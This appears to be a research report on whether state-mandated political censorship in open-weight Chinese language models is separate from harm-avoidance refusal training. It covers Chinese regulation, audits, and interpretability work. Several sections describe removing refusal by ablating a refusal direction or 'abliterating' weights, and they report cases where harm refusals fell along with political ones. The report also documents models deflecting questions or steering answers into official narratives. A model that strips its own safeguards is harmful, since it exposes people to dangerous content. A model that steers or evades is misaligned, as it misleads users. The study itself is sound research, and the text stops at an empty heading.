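# Political Restrictions Required by Law and Harm-Avoidance Training in Open-Weight Language Models

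## Two kinds of restriction, and what it would mean for them to be separate

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, decline some requests. Suppose one user asks a Chinese model what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, when the Chinese army violently suppressed mass protests in Beijing, and another asks it how to make a weapon. The model may well refuse both, even in the same words, but its developer had a different reason for each refusal. Chinese regulation requires companies to keep certain political content out of their models' answers. Developers inside and outside China train their models to withhold instructions for making weapons because those instructions could get people killed. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, give a standard example of this second kind of refusal, in which a request for bomb-making instructions gets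 the reply "Sorry, I cannot provide information on that."

*Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) tested Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 340 sensitive prompts about Chinese politics and 100 harmful prompts. With evasive and propagandistic answers counted as refusals, the model refused 92% of the political prompts and 99% of the harmful ones. Qwen3-8B, a smaller Alibaba model, refused a much narrower range of political prompts. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), which counted only hard refusals, found them on all eight prompts about Tiananmen but on just 9 of 120 prompts across fifteen political topics.

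Anyone can download and alter these models, so researchers can test whether the political and harm restrictions are separate inside them. The answer depends a good deal on what "separate" means.

### Where a restriction can sit

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Beyond the binary*, from the think tank CFG, points out that nobody can contain such a model after its release, and that others can retrain it to bypass its developer's safeguards.

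Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, and picks up facts and habits of phrasing as it does. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model answers, for instance by training it on sample replies or rewarding replies that people prefer. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, argues that post-training mostly leaves the model's knowledge in place and changes whether that knowledge appears in its answers.

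While a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called internal activations. Researchers can read these numbers and change them during processing. Frank uses these activations to divide the path from prompt to answer into detection (the activations distinguish a sensitive topic from other topics), routing (a learned step links that topic to a kind of response) and output. Frank offers this division as a description that fits the experiments, but other internal arrangements could produce the same results.

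A restriction can also sit outside the model. A company that offers a chatbot may run a service filter, which separately checks the user's request or the model's reply. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a restriction in the provider's own systems applies only to that provider's service, while a restriction in the weights is included in every downloaded copy. Developers commonly use both. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes "defence-in-depth", which combines safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring. When someone runs the weights on their own computer, only the safeguards from training remain.

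Auditors who access a model through a company's service therefore see the combined output of the filter and the model. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, treated server error codes as a sign of filtering. This is a reasonable guess, but servers also return errors for other reasons.

### Who decides, whom the rule protects and what it covers

A state-mandated restriction is a limit on political content that a law or regulator requires a developer to impose. Harm-avoidance training is post-training that makes a model decline requests likely to harm people, such as requests for help with weapons or fraud.

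The state decides what a mandated restriction covers, but the developer has to turn it into something a model can follow. Liu and colleagues compare this to how China delegates social media censorship to private companies. They expect developers to restrict more than the state requires, because a company risks punishment for letting forbidden content through but risks much less by refusing too often. For harm avoidance, the developer usually decides what to restrict as well as how, under varying pressure from law and public opinion.

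The two restrictions also protect different parties. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) describes safety refusals as protecting users from harmful content, and censorship as suppressing politically sensitive content, often under outside rules or pressure. China's rules for generative AI, for example, protect the state by forbidding content that would "incite the splitting of the country". Political restrictions therefore cover particular events, leaders and territorial claims, most of them specific to one country, whereas safety restrictions cover subjects such as bomb-making, which is equally dangerous in any country.

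The boundary between the two kinds of restriction is unclear. García-Ferrero and colleagues regard a refusal rate of 30–40% on their political prompts as a reasonable target, since some of those prompts involve incitement to insurrection or acts that carry severe legal penalties. A developer with no political mandate might train its model to refuse such prompts too. Laws can also require harm avoidance, so a refusal required by law could be either kind of restriction.

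Some models are also cautious about politics in general. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will assist information operations, checks for this by comparing a model's compliance on two sets of claims. One set is benign, and the other contains 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as the claim that the army violently suppressed the 1989 protests. Claude Opus 5, from the American company Anthropic, complied on 83% of the China-critical claims and 70% of the benign ones. A low compliance rate in that model therefore reflects broad political caution, not special protection of China. Without the comparison, an auditor could easily have mistaken that caution for censorship or for skill at spotting harm.

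### Refusal, deflection and narrative steering

A refusal is an explicit statement that the model will not answer or help. In deflection, the model withholds help without openly refusing, perhaps by changing the subject or by claiming not to remember a famous event. In narrative steering, the model answers but frames the topic as an official position does. Asked about 1989, a steered model might describe a minor disturbance that the authorities handled with restraint.

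Researchers do not agree on which of these to count. García-Ferrero and colleagues gave their automated judge a list of twelve categories of refusal, including "narrative manipulation" and feigned ignorance. Yadav and colleagues count only explicit refusals and exclude what they call soft censorship, such as selective framing and historical revisionism. The two teams' refusal rates therefore measure different things.

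The choice can reverse a conclusion. Frank put 16 political prompts in Chinese to successive Alibaba models. Qwen3-8B, released in April 2025, refused four. Qwen3.5-4B, released in February 2026, refused none, but its answers received the top score on a five-point scale of agreement with Communist Party framing. Both models gave roughly neutral answers about matched Western events, such as the Kent State shootings. Counting only refusals would suggest that the restriction had vanished between the two releases. The size of the steering effect is uncertain because the scores come from a single automated judge, and Frank found that such judges flag political evasion two to three times as often as human raters do.

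A steered answer also does not prove that a regulator required it. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, asked Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, an American model from NVIDIA, whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. The probability of a "yes" was 0.91 when the statement was written in the Simplified characters of mainland China and 0.06 when it was written in the Traditional characters of Taiwan. Across 740,000 Chinese web documents, Ko found that Simplified text about Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as Traditional text did. The model may have learned this pattern in pre-training. NVIDIA also used post-training data generated with Chinese models, and Ko could not determine whether that contributed.

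### Five senses of "distinct layer"

People who call political restrictions a separate layer may be making any of five claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. *A different legal source.* A regulator demands one restriction and the developer chooses the other. Legal texts can settle this, but they reveal nothing about the model. A developer could satisfy both demands with a single batch of training examples.

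2. *A different place.* The political restriction sits in the service filter and the harm restriction in the weights, or the reverse. The test is to download the model and ask again. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models refuse more often when a request concerns China, and that this gap appears among open-weight models too. A filter therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

3. *A different trigger.* Different features of a request set off the two restrictions. Researchers can hold a request fixed and change only its referent, the country or government that it is about. If the model refuses only the version about China, the harmfulness of the task cannot explain the difference. Yadav and colleagues took another route. They reduced each prompt to its topics, put those into the mild question "Can you answer questions about …?", and counted any refusal that remained as censorship, on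 the grounds that the potentially harmful request had gone.

4. *A different internal representation.* Political sensitivity and harmfulness leave different traces in the activations. Researchers usually look for these as directions, lines in the space of activations along which one concept varies.

5. *Removability.* Somebody can take one restriction out and leave the other working. For a person who downloads a model this is the sense with practical consequences.

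A difference in how a model represents two restrictions does not show that one can be removed without the other. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal and other non-compliance, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. The directions differed markedly, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). Yet pushing the activations along any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more of everything, including harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal.

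The reverse inference is safer. If an edit removes political refusals and leaves harm refusals unchanged, something inside the model must differ between the two. García-Ferrero and colleagues did this with the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, where political refusals fell from 92% to 24% and harm refusals stayed at 99%. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the same method cut political refusals from 89% to 33%, but harm refusals also fell, from 99% to 55%.

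### Three candidate pictures

Suppose that both restrictions do sit in the weights. There are then three simple ways in which a model could implement them.

The first possibility is *one common mechanism*. Post-training has taught the model a single category of unwanted requests, which includes both questions about Tiananmen and requests about bombs, and the model refuses anything in it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) supports this idea. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues removed one direction from a model's activations and largely disabled its refusal of harmful requests. Adding the direction made the model refuse harmless ones. But they found and tested the direction on harmful and harmless instructions, so their results don't show whether it also controls refusals on political topics.

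In the second, *separate triggers share one refusal output*. The model detects political sensitivity and harm separately, and both detectors feed the same refusal mechanism. The abstract of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports a similar split on the harm side. Steering along a harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, whereas steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the models' assessment of harmfulness. This arrangement also fits Joad and colleagues' finding that many kinds of refusal share a core of internal features, while other features are specific to particular kinds.

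In the third picture, two fully separate mechanisms each have their own trigger and their own route to a refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues report regions of activation space with up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal, so a model has more than one internal direction that controls refusing. This is compatible with the third picture, but they did not assign any of those dimensions to politics.

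Two interventions can distinguish between the two pictures. One removes refusal in the usual way. It uses harmful and harmless requests to find the refusal direction, then deletes the component of the activations along that direction (ablation) or edits the weights to the same effect (abliteration). The other intervention removes only the political trigger.

| Picture | Refusal removed, with harmful requests used to find it | Only the political trigger removed |
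|---|---|---|
| One common mechanism | Both kinds of refusal stop | No clean edit exists: harm refusals weaken along with political ones |
| Separate triggers, shared refusal output | Both kinds of refusal stop | Political refusals stop, harm refusals stay |
| Two fully separate mechanisms | Harm refusals stop, political refusals stay | Political refusals stop, harm refusals stay |

A study needs to apply both interventions to the same model to distinguish all the possibilities in the table. Removing refusal cannot show whether the two restrictions share a mechanism or only an output, and removing the political trigger cannot show whether they share only an output or have fully separate mechanisms.

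Failed attempts to separate the two kinds of refusal are also weaker evidence than successful ones. On the 80-billion-parameter model, García-Ferrero and colleagues also tried a cruder way of computing the direction. It reduced political refusals to 33%, but it also reduced harm refusals to 81%. Their better method left harm refusals at 99% in the same model, so the cruder method caused the damage. The poor result on the 4-billion-parameter model may therefore mean that small models don't separate different kinds of refusal, as García-Ferrero and colleagues believe, or only that nobody has yet found a precise enough edit.

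Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested whether two kinds of refusal come from one shared mechanism or two separate circuits, though they used no political prompts. They compared how Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT refuses harmful requests with how it refuses to disclose its own instructions. Disabling the features tied to harm at a middle layer cut harm refusals from 100% to 55% and left the other refusals at 100%. Disabling the features tied to questions about the model itself cut those other refusals to 35% and left harm refusals at 95%. Khindkar and Povarova conclude that separate circuits are more likely. At a late layer, however, disabling the harm features weakened both kinds of refusal, which is similar to what would happen if they shared a final stage. With 10 to 20 test prompts per category, the question remains open even for Gemma.

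The same experiment shows that a model can stop refusing a question without answering it. On questions about the model itself, most of the refusals that disappeared became deflections, and the model disclosed hardly more than before.

All three pictures describe only how a model comes to refuse, so they don't explain steering. Ko tested an abliterated Alibaba model that no longer refused any questions about 1989 but still used Beijing's official names for the events in its own voice. If the political trigger also drives steering, removing it should end the official phrasing along with the refusals. Phrasing that the model absorbed from its pre-training text should survive both abliteration and the removal of the trigger.

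## What Chinese law requires and how developers carry it out

China's main regulation on chatbots is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued it with six other government bodies in July 2023. The Measures are short and general, but technical standards turn them into numerical targets that developers can train models to meet. These targets help explain why political restrictions end up in a model's weights.

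### The Interim Measures and their scope

Article 4 requires providers to restrict political content and to prevent other kinds of harm. Its first item requires them to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites the subversion of state power, endangers national security, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. The same item forbids the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity. Later items cover discrimination, unfair competition, privacy, reputation, and harm to people's physical and mental health.

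Article 2 limits these duties to services that provide generated content to the public in mainland China. The Measures do not cover organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A developer that releases open weights for anyone to download is not obviously providing such a service. On a plain reading, the duties fall on whoever uses those weights to run a public chatbot in mainland China. The scope rule does not require developers to give users elsewhere a model that avoids subjects such as Tiananmen.

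Developers still have reasons to release the restricted version. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also run chat services in China, so they need a restricted model anyway. Training a second version without the political restrictions would cost money and might displease the authorities. The filing system that most public chatbots must go through is another reason.

### Filing before launch

A service must file with the regulator if it has "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation". *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview of Chinese AI rules from the law firm Han Kun, traces this criterion to 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and 2023 rules on synthetic media. The criterion concerns a service's influence over the public, not how dangerous the model's technical knowledge might be, so a private laboratory's model for designing toxins would not meet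 it.

The register has grown quickly. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, gives 611 services and 306 apps as of November 2025. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the totals at 748 and 435 by the end of that year. By 31 October 2026 they had reached 1,245 and 955, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The apps call a model that is already on file, so they need only a simpler registration with a local office. Every app must display its model's name and the filing or registration number.

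TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, required providers that built services on another company's foundation model (a general model that others adapt) to choose one that was already on file. A developer that hoped to supply models to Chinese businesses therefore had to get them through the filing process. The national standard that followed in 2025 does not repeat this clause, but an app can use the simpler registration process only if it uses a filed model.

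The regulator also acts against products after launch. The law firm Merits & Tree's newsletter *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that the first phase of an official campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. These totals cover rule-breaking in general, so they don't measure political enforcement.

### One list of risks

To file, a provider carries out a safety assessment, or hires an outside agency to do it, and submits a report. The committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards published the assessment method as TC260-003 in February 2024. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). If the provider does the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal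 compliance must sign the report, which gives them a personal reason to be cautious.

The successor is the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025 and translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud helped draft the standard, including the tests that their own models face. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, and CSET finds it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard. CEIAS treats the tests as a condition of approval. Both could be right, since a regulator can check a test report at filing much more easily than whether a company updates its keyword list every week.

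Both documents contain the same list of 31 risks, in five groups:

- eight violations of "core socialist values"
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, including defamation and invasion of privacy
- two failures of accuracy or usefulness in sensitive services such as medical advice

The group on socialist values begins with three risks to the state: incitement to subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism or social instability. The next three entries are terrorism, ethnic hatred, and violence and pornography, which developers in many countries restrict without any political mandate. The last two, false and harmful information and anything else the law prohibits, could each cover political content or ordinary harm.

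The Chinese titles of both documents use the word *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security". CSET's translators chose "safety" because most of the text is about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems. A Chinese engineer who works on a model's *anquan* may therefore be preventing it from helping people make bombs, restricting what it says about Taiwan, or both.

The list is less complete on the dangers that safety researchers elsewhere study most. CSET's translation of the 2024 document includes a general instruction to focus on AI that might write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, and to be cautious about AI that can deceive people or copy itself. None of these dangers is among the 31 risks, and the 2025 standard omits the instruction. A request for bomb-making instructions would presumably count as promoting terrorism or violence, or as prohibited content. But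 no entry requires developers to write test questions about weapons, while separatism has its own entry.

Chinese law therefore mixes political restrictions with restrictions on harmful content, and researchers have adopted the same grouping. *ChineseSafe* (2024) tests whether language models can identify unsafe Chinese content, using 205,034 examples in four classes and ten sub-classes. The paper presents three categories as almost entirely missing from earlier Chinese benchmarks: political sensitivity, pornography, and "variant and homophonic words", which are altered or sound-alike spellings that can disguise forbidden terms. A model's overall score on such a benchmark combines its ability to identify dissent with its ability to identify harm, so a high score is hard to interpret as evidence of either.

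### What it takes to pass

The assessment includes three tests of the model's answers. The 2025 standard sets these minimum sizes and pass marks, which are the same as in 2024:

| What the test measures | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain any listed risk | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of every risk |
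| Whether the model refuses forbidden questions | 500 questions covering the 17 risks in the groups on socialist values and discrimination | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers permitted questions | 500 questions covering 13 subjects | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Suppose a company writes the smallest question banks allowed and tests its model on every question. The model may answer at most 25 of the 500 forbidden questions and refuse at most 25 of the 500 permitted ones. With a sample of 300 questions from each bank, the limit is 15 errors of each type.

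The bank of questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A model may refuse at most 15 of 300 questions sampled at random from this bank, so one that refused everything about Chinese politics and history would fail. However, each subject needs only 20 questions. If the bank has 500 questions, a model could refuse all 20 about Chinese history and still pass, because the sample would contain about 12 of them on average.

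CEIAS thinks that companies most likely write their own permitted questions, since these are not public. If so, a company could choose questions far from anything sensitive, and its model could pass while refusing many harmless questions close to a forbidden topic. The first test in the table doesn't discourage such refusals, because a refusal contains none of the listed risks and so counts as safe. These incentives fit Liu and colleagues' expectation that developers restrict more than the state requires.

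The pass marks also pool political questions with all the others. Each of the 17 risks in the forbidden bank needs at least 20 questions, so the three risks to the state could account for between 60 and 220 of the 500. If there were only 60, a model could answer 25 of them and still pass, provided it refused everything else. On paper, a regulator that saw only the overall score could not tell whether a model had failed to refuse questions about subversion or about violence.

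Where a refusal would count as an error, a developer has reason to teach the model to answer in the official framing. For example, a model may have to answer a question about the Communist Party's history, but an answer that harms the national image contains a listed risk. An answer that follows the official account meets both requirements, so narrative steering can be a way of complying with these rules. The 2024 document directly encouraged this by instructing providers to check users' input "so as to guide the model to generate positive" content. Both versions also define accuracy partly as agreement with "mainstream perception".

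### Where developers can build compliance in

A developer can change the training data, the model's behaviour in post-training, or the service around the model. The standards require some work on all three.

Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, the developer must check a sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not use that source. The developer must then filter all the data it has collected. At least 96% of the items must be clean in a manual check of at least 4,000, and 98% must be clean in an automated check of at least a tenth of the data. The 2024 document also barred information that China blocks under its internet rules. China completed a more detailed standard on training data in April 2025, but CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*,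 a translation of the draft, notes that CSET had not found a public copy of the final text.

Companies keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords for both filtering and testing, and update it weekly. Each risk in the group on socialist values needs at least 200 keywords, and each kind of discrimination needs at least 100. These minimums add up to 2,500, so each company decides how to divide the other 7,500 between politics and everything else.

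Unlike the other methods, data filtering can prevent a model from learning a fact at all, in which case nobody can recover it by editing the weights afterwards. But Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, consider it effectively impossible to remove all objectionable content from such large datasets. The standard's own thresholds allow a few per cent of the data to be objectionable, which would be tens of millions of documents in a collection of a billion.

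CSET's translation of the 2025 standard describes two measures a developer might take in post-training. One is to use a bank of risky questions to improve the model, and then test it again. The other is to fine-tune the model on "safety" data, which consists of examples labelled by human annotators. At least one reviewer must approve each example. The standard distinguishes this data from the data that teaches a model to perform ordinary tasks, and recommends storing the two separately. It does not separate political risks from harms in the same way, and recommends that annotators' instructions cover all 31 risks. A developer who followed this advice would train the model on a single collection of examples that included separatism, pornography and defamation.

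Training on such a collection could easily produce the "one common mechanism" described earlier, though a model can still learn separate features for each topic from mixed examples. If a company followed the advice to train on risky questions by reusing those from its compliance tests, the political restriction could also become narrow. That would fit the narrow range of political refusals Frank found in Qwen3-8B, though that range could have other causes.

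The standard makes it difficult for a provider to avoid political post-training by putting a filter in front of an unrestricted model. It defines "model-generated content" as the model's direct output before any other processing, and requires at least 90% of this content to be free of the listed risks. This definition is probably the strongest reason in the legal texts for putting political restrictions in the weights. Restrictions in the weights stay in any copy of that model that the developer releases abroad. The 2025 standard also requires the test questions to cover every language that the service supports, so a model with an English service has to pass in English too.

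### What the service filters add

A 90% pass mark allows up to one risky answer in ten, but the state may punish a company for a single one. Providers therefore add filters, and the standard requires them to screen users' input with keywords, classification models or other means. Ablove and colleagues studied this filtering in five Chinese chat services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. In March 2025 they asked each service 80 politically sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, repeating every question five times. They also decrypted the traffic between each service and their browser to see text that the server sent but the page didn't display.

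All five services blocked some questions on arrival and some answers during or after generation. Three also blocked after a web search had returned results. When Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent an answer naming Xi Jinping, but the user saw only an error message with a "content security warning". Of the 230 blocks by DeepSeek's service, 62% came after the model had begun to answer. In those cases the filter stopped an answer the model was already producing, so the weights were less restrictive than the service.

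The filters on incoming questions were very consistent. Four of the services blocked the same questions in all five runs, including "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both forms of Chinese. The filters on answers were less consistent because they depended on what the model wrote each time. They removed an answer at least once for 349 questions, but did so every time for only 29 of them.

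Companies under the same law filtered their chatbots to very different degrees. Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 question versions at least once, and Doubao blocked 14. These counts may overstate how much freer Doubao was, because a company can rely more on training and less on filters. Ablove and colleagues focused on filters and recorded the models' own refusals only in passing.

Those refusals were much less consistent. Questions that sometimes triggered one did so in about three out of five runs on average. When asked why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, had lost his post, Qwen described a normal rotation of officials in one run and reported his dismissal in four. This variability gives providers a reason not to rely on training alone. However, some of it may come from web search, which the services had switched on and which could have returned different results between runs.

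DeepSeek responded to a request to explain the Great Leap Forward, the campaign under Mao Zedong that led to a catastrophic famine, with a standard harm-avoidance refusal. The reply called the model "an AI assistant designed to provide helpful and harmless responses". This wording would be expected if political and harmful requests share a refusal output, but it could also appear if annotators had pasted one stock reply into two otherwise separate sets of examples.

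Ablove and colleagues note that the open-source versions of these models lack the filters. A downloaded model therefore lacks the most consistent part of the political restriction, the block on incoming questions, but retains the less consistent part. The study can't show whether harm restrictions are also split between filters and weights, because all its questions were politically sensitive.

The 2025 standard does cover products that run a model on a phone or other device instead of the provider's servers. These products must include a safety module that reviews the output with a keyword library, keeps logs and fetches updates when the device goes online. Such products are starting to appear on the register. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports seven phone-based services among the filings for July and August 2026, and the Cyberspace Administration of China lists three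 more for September and October. These rules apply to a provider's finished product. A person who downloads only the weights gets no such module, and the standard does not require the developer to supply one.

### Whether Beijing will restrict open releases

The Chinese government has so far let companies publish model weights, even though these releases leave out the filters that carry out much of the required censorship. Observers have predicted a crackdown since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government could certainly stop these releases but has chosen not to. Officials evidently did not regard recent releases such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

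In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", but also for "security and controllability" and for measures against loss of control over AI. Webster takes this to mean that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them, though some commentators took the speech as a firm commitment to openness. Open releases benefit China considerably by putting Chinese technology into products around the world, attracting investors and talent to startups, and undercutting the expensive closed models of American companies.

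Webster doubts that fear of dissent will end this policy. Anyone who used an open model to organise opposition would still have to reach people through Chinese platforms, which verify users' identities and monitor what they write. Running the most capable models at full capacity can also take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Webster considers it entirely possible that cyberattacks on Chinese interests would shift policy towards control, but sees no sign that this has happened yet.

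Another of Webster's reasons is that the models have "some degree of political discipline built into the weights" when companies release them. This is the weakest of the reasons because it assumes the discipline stays in place after release. García-Ferrero and colleagues removed most of an Alibaba model's political refusals, and anyone with the weights and enough skill could attempt the same. Webster's argument from surveillance would hold even if every downloaded copy answered freely.

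## Audits that compare Chinese models with others

If Chinese law leads developers to restrict political content, their models should avoid or slant political topics more than models from elsewhere. Researchers test this by asking models from several countries the same questions. They find that the Chinese models do avoid or slant these topics more, although most recent ones rarely refuse to answer. Few of these audits also test harmful requests, so there is much less evidence on whether models that are strict about political topics are also strict about harmful requests.

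### Nine models and 145 questions

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Four of the models were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five were American (three of OpenAI's GPT models and two versions of Llama 2, one of them an "uncensored" variant). Pan and Xu drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, events that China had censored on social media, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. Because a model's answer can change from one run to the next, they asked each question in 100 separate conversations, shuffling the order each time, though they managed fewer runs with Ernie Bot.

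Pan and Xu counted refusals by searching for short replies containing phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot". When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The highest rate for an American model was 2.8%, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were at 0%. The Chinese models also generally wrote shorter answers, even when refusals were excluded.

The results on accuracy are less clear. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the key parts of the correct one. For example, an answer about Gao Yu had to include the fact that she is a journalist who was arrested. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for the GPT models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM had rates of about 8%, no worse than the American models. BaiChuan refused many questions, which gave it fewer chances to give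 a false answer, but that can't explain ChatGLM's low rate.

Some of the inaccurate answers disputed the question's premise, and others left out the main point. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu treat such answers as a sign of censorship but acknowledge that a model may also make things up because its training data contained little about a subject.

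Chinese models might also refuse more because they are technically weaker or built for a different market. Pan and Xu checked this with 30 less sensitive questions from their set, on topics that China allows people to discuss. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions, so a general weakness can't explain all of the difference in refusals.

A model that had absorbed censorship from Chinese text should be more evasive in Chinese. The models did refuse more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

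The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less often than the three later Chinese models. Its earlier release might explain the difference, but its academic origins might explain it just as well.

Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational. They compared existing models at particular times, so they can't establish that regulation caused the differences. They also accessed the models through APIs, so some of the refusals may have come from service filters rather than the models themselves.

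### Newer models refuse less and steer more

Three of the four Chinese models in that study date from 2023, and the fourth from early 2025. Several audits from 2026 cover newer ones. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked models hundreds of open-ended political questions for the evaluation company Vals AI. The main chart covers 25 models, ten of them Chinese. Ozerov found that most recent Chinese models rarely refuse and often endorse official positions instead. DeepSeek's latest model is the exception, with a high refusal rate on political topics.

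Chinese models sometimes criticise the Chinese government. When Ozerov asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, answered "Yes" and pointed to extensive documentation. The models' ranking on Ozerov's scale of "pro-China lean" only partly follows their country of origin. DeepSeek R1 has the highest score, but the South Korean model Solar Pro 4 ranks above four of the Chinese models, and the Chinese model MiMo V2.6 Pro ranks below three American ones.

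These rankings depend partly on how an auditor scores refusals. Ozerov's chart lets readers count refusals as neutral, count them as pro-China or leave them out. A model that refuses as often as DeepSeek's latest model could look moderate if refusals count as neutral and extreme if they count as pro-China.

The German company Aleph Alpha published a test of 967 hand-picked questions in September 2026. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), an article on a Czech technology site, six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers to 17–41% of the questions. Otherwise they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers to 70%, and the French model Mistral Small to 92%. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused to answer about two-thirds of the questions, which supports Ozerov's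 finding that DeepSeek is unusual.

Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in making Chinese competitors look unreliable. But as Jarvis AI points out, Aleph Alpha published its method and sample answers for others to check.

The Chinese models mostly gave balanced answers to questions unrelated to China. But when asked about censorship in the United States, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 began with a fairly balanced account and ended by defending China's management of the internet. CEIAS found the same pattern on questions about other countries' politics. On sensitive topics, Moonshot's Kimi switched to Communist Party messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter. An auditor who uses questions about other countries as a neutral control may therefore underestimate the effect of the political training.

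The clearest figures for a change over time come from models that accept images as well as text. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested seven Chinese and two other open-weight models on 200 politically sensitive or related images. They scored refusal separately from "state-aligned framing", which is close to what this report calls narrative steering. Four of the Chinese models were successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen series:

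| Model | Explicit refusal | State-aligned framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Frank found a similar shift in Alibaba's text models. The newer models in the table are slightly larger, and the last has a different architecture, so a change in political training may not explain the whole trend. The newer models also write much longer answers, which gives them more room to add an official framing.

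Users and automated audits can miss a slanted answer more easily than a refusal. A keyword search that Yang and colleagues ran on their own data found 73% of explicit refusals but less than 5% of steered answers. A refusal count like Pan and Xu's would therefore miss almost all the steering in the newer models, though an accuracy check would catch some of it.

Better detection depends on judges, who often disagree. Yang and colleagues used two language models as judges, and each missed more than half of the answers that at least two of three human experts had flagged as steered. The experts often disagreed with one another too. Frank's automated judges erred the other way, flagging more evasion than human raters did. The direction of the results is therefore more reliable than their size. Steering was 3.2 times as common in Chinese models as in the others according to one of Yang and colleagues'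 judges, but only 1.6 times as common according to the second.

Steering also depended on whether the model recognised the subject. When Yang and colleagues named a sensitive subject in text, the models steered 36.5% of the time and refused 25% of the time. When they showed an image of the same subject without naming it, the models steered only 9.8% of the time and hardly ever refused. A silhouette of the 1989 hunger strike still produced steered answers in 9 of 54 trials, whereas silhouettes of a cat and a child produced none. This suggests that recognising the subject triggers the official framing, as detection and routing would predict.

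### The same model in another language or setting

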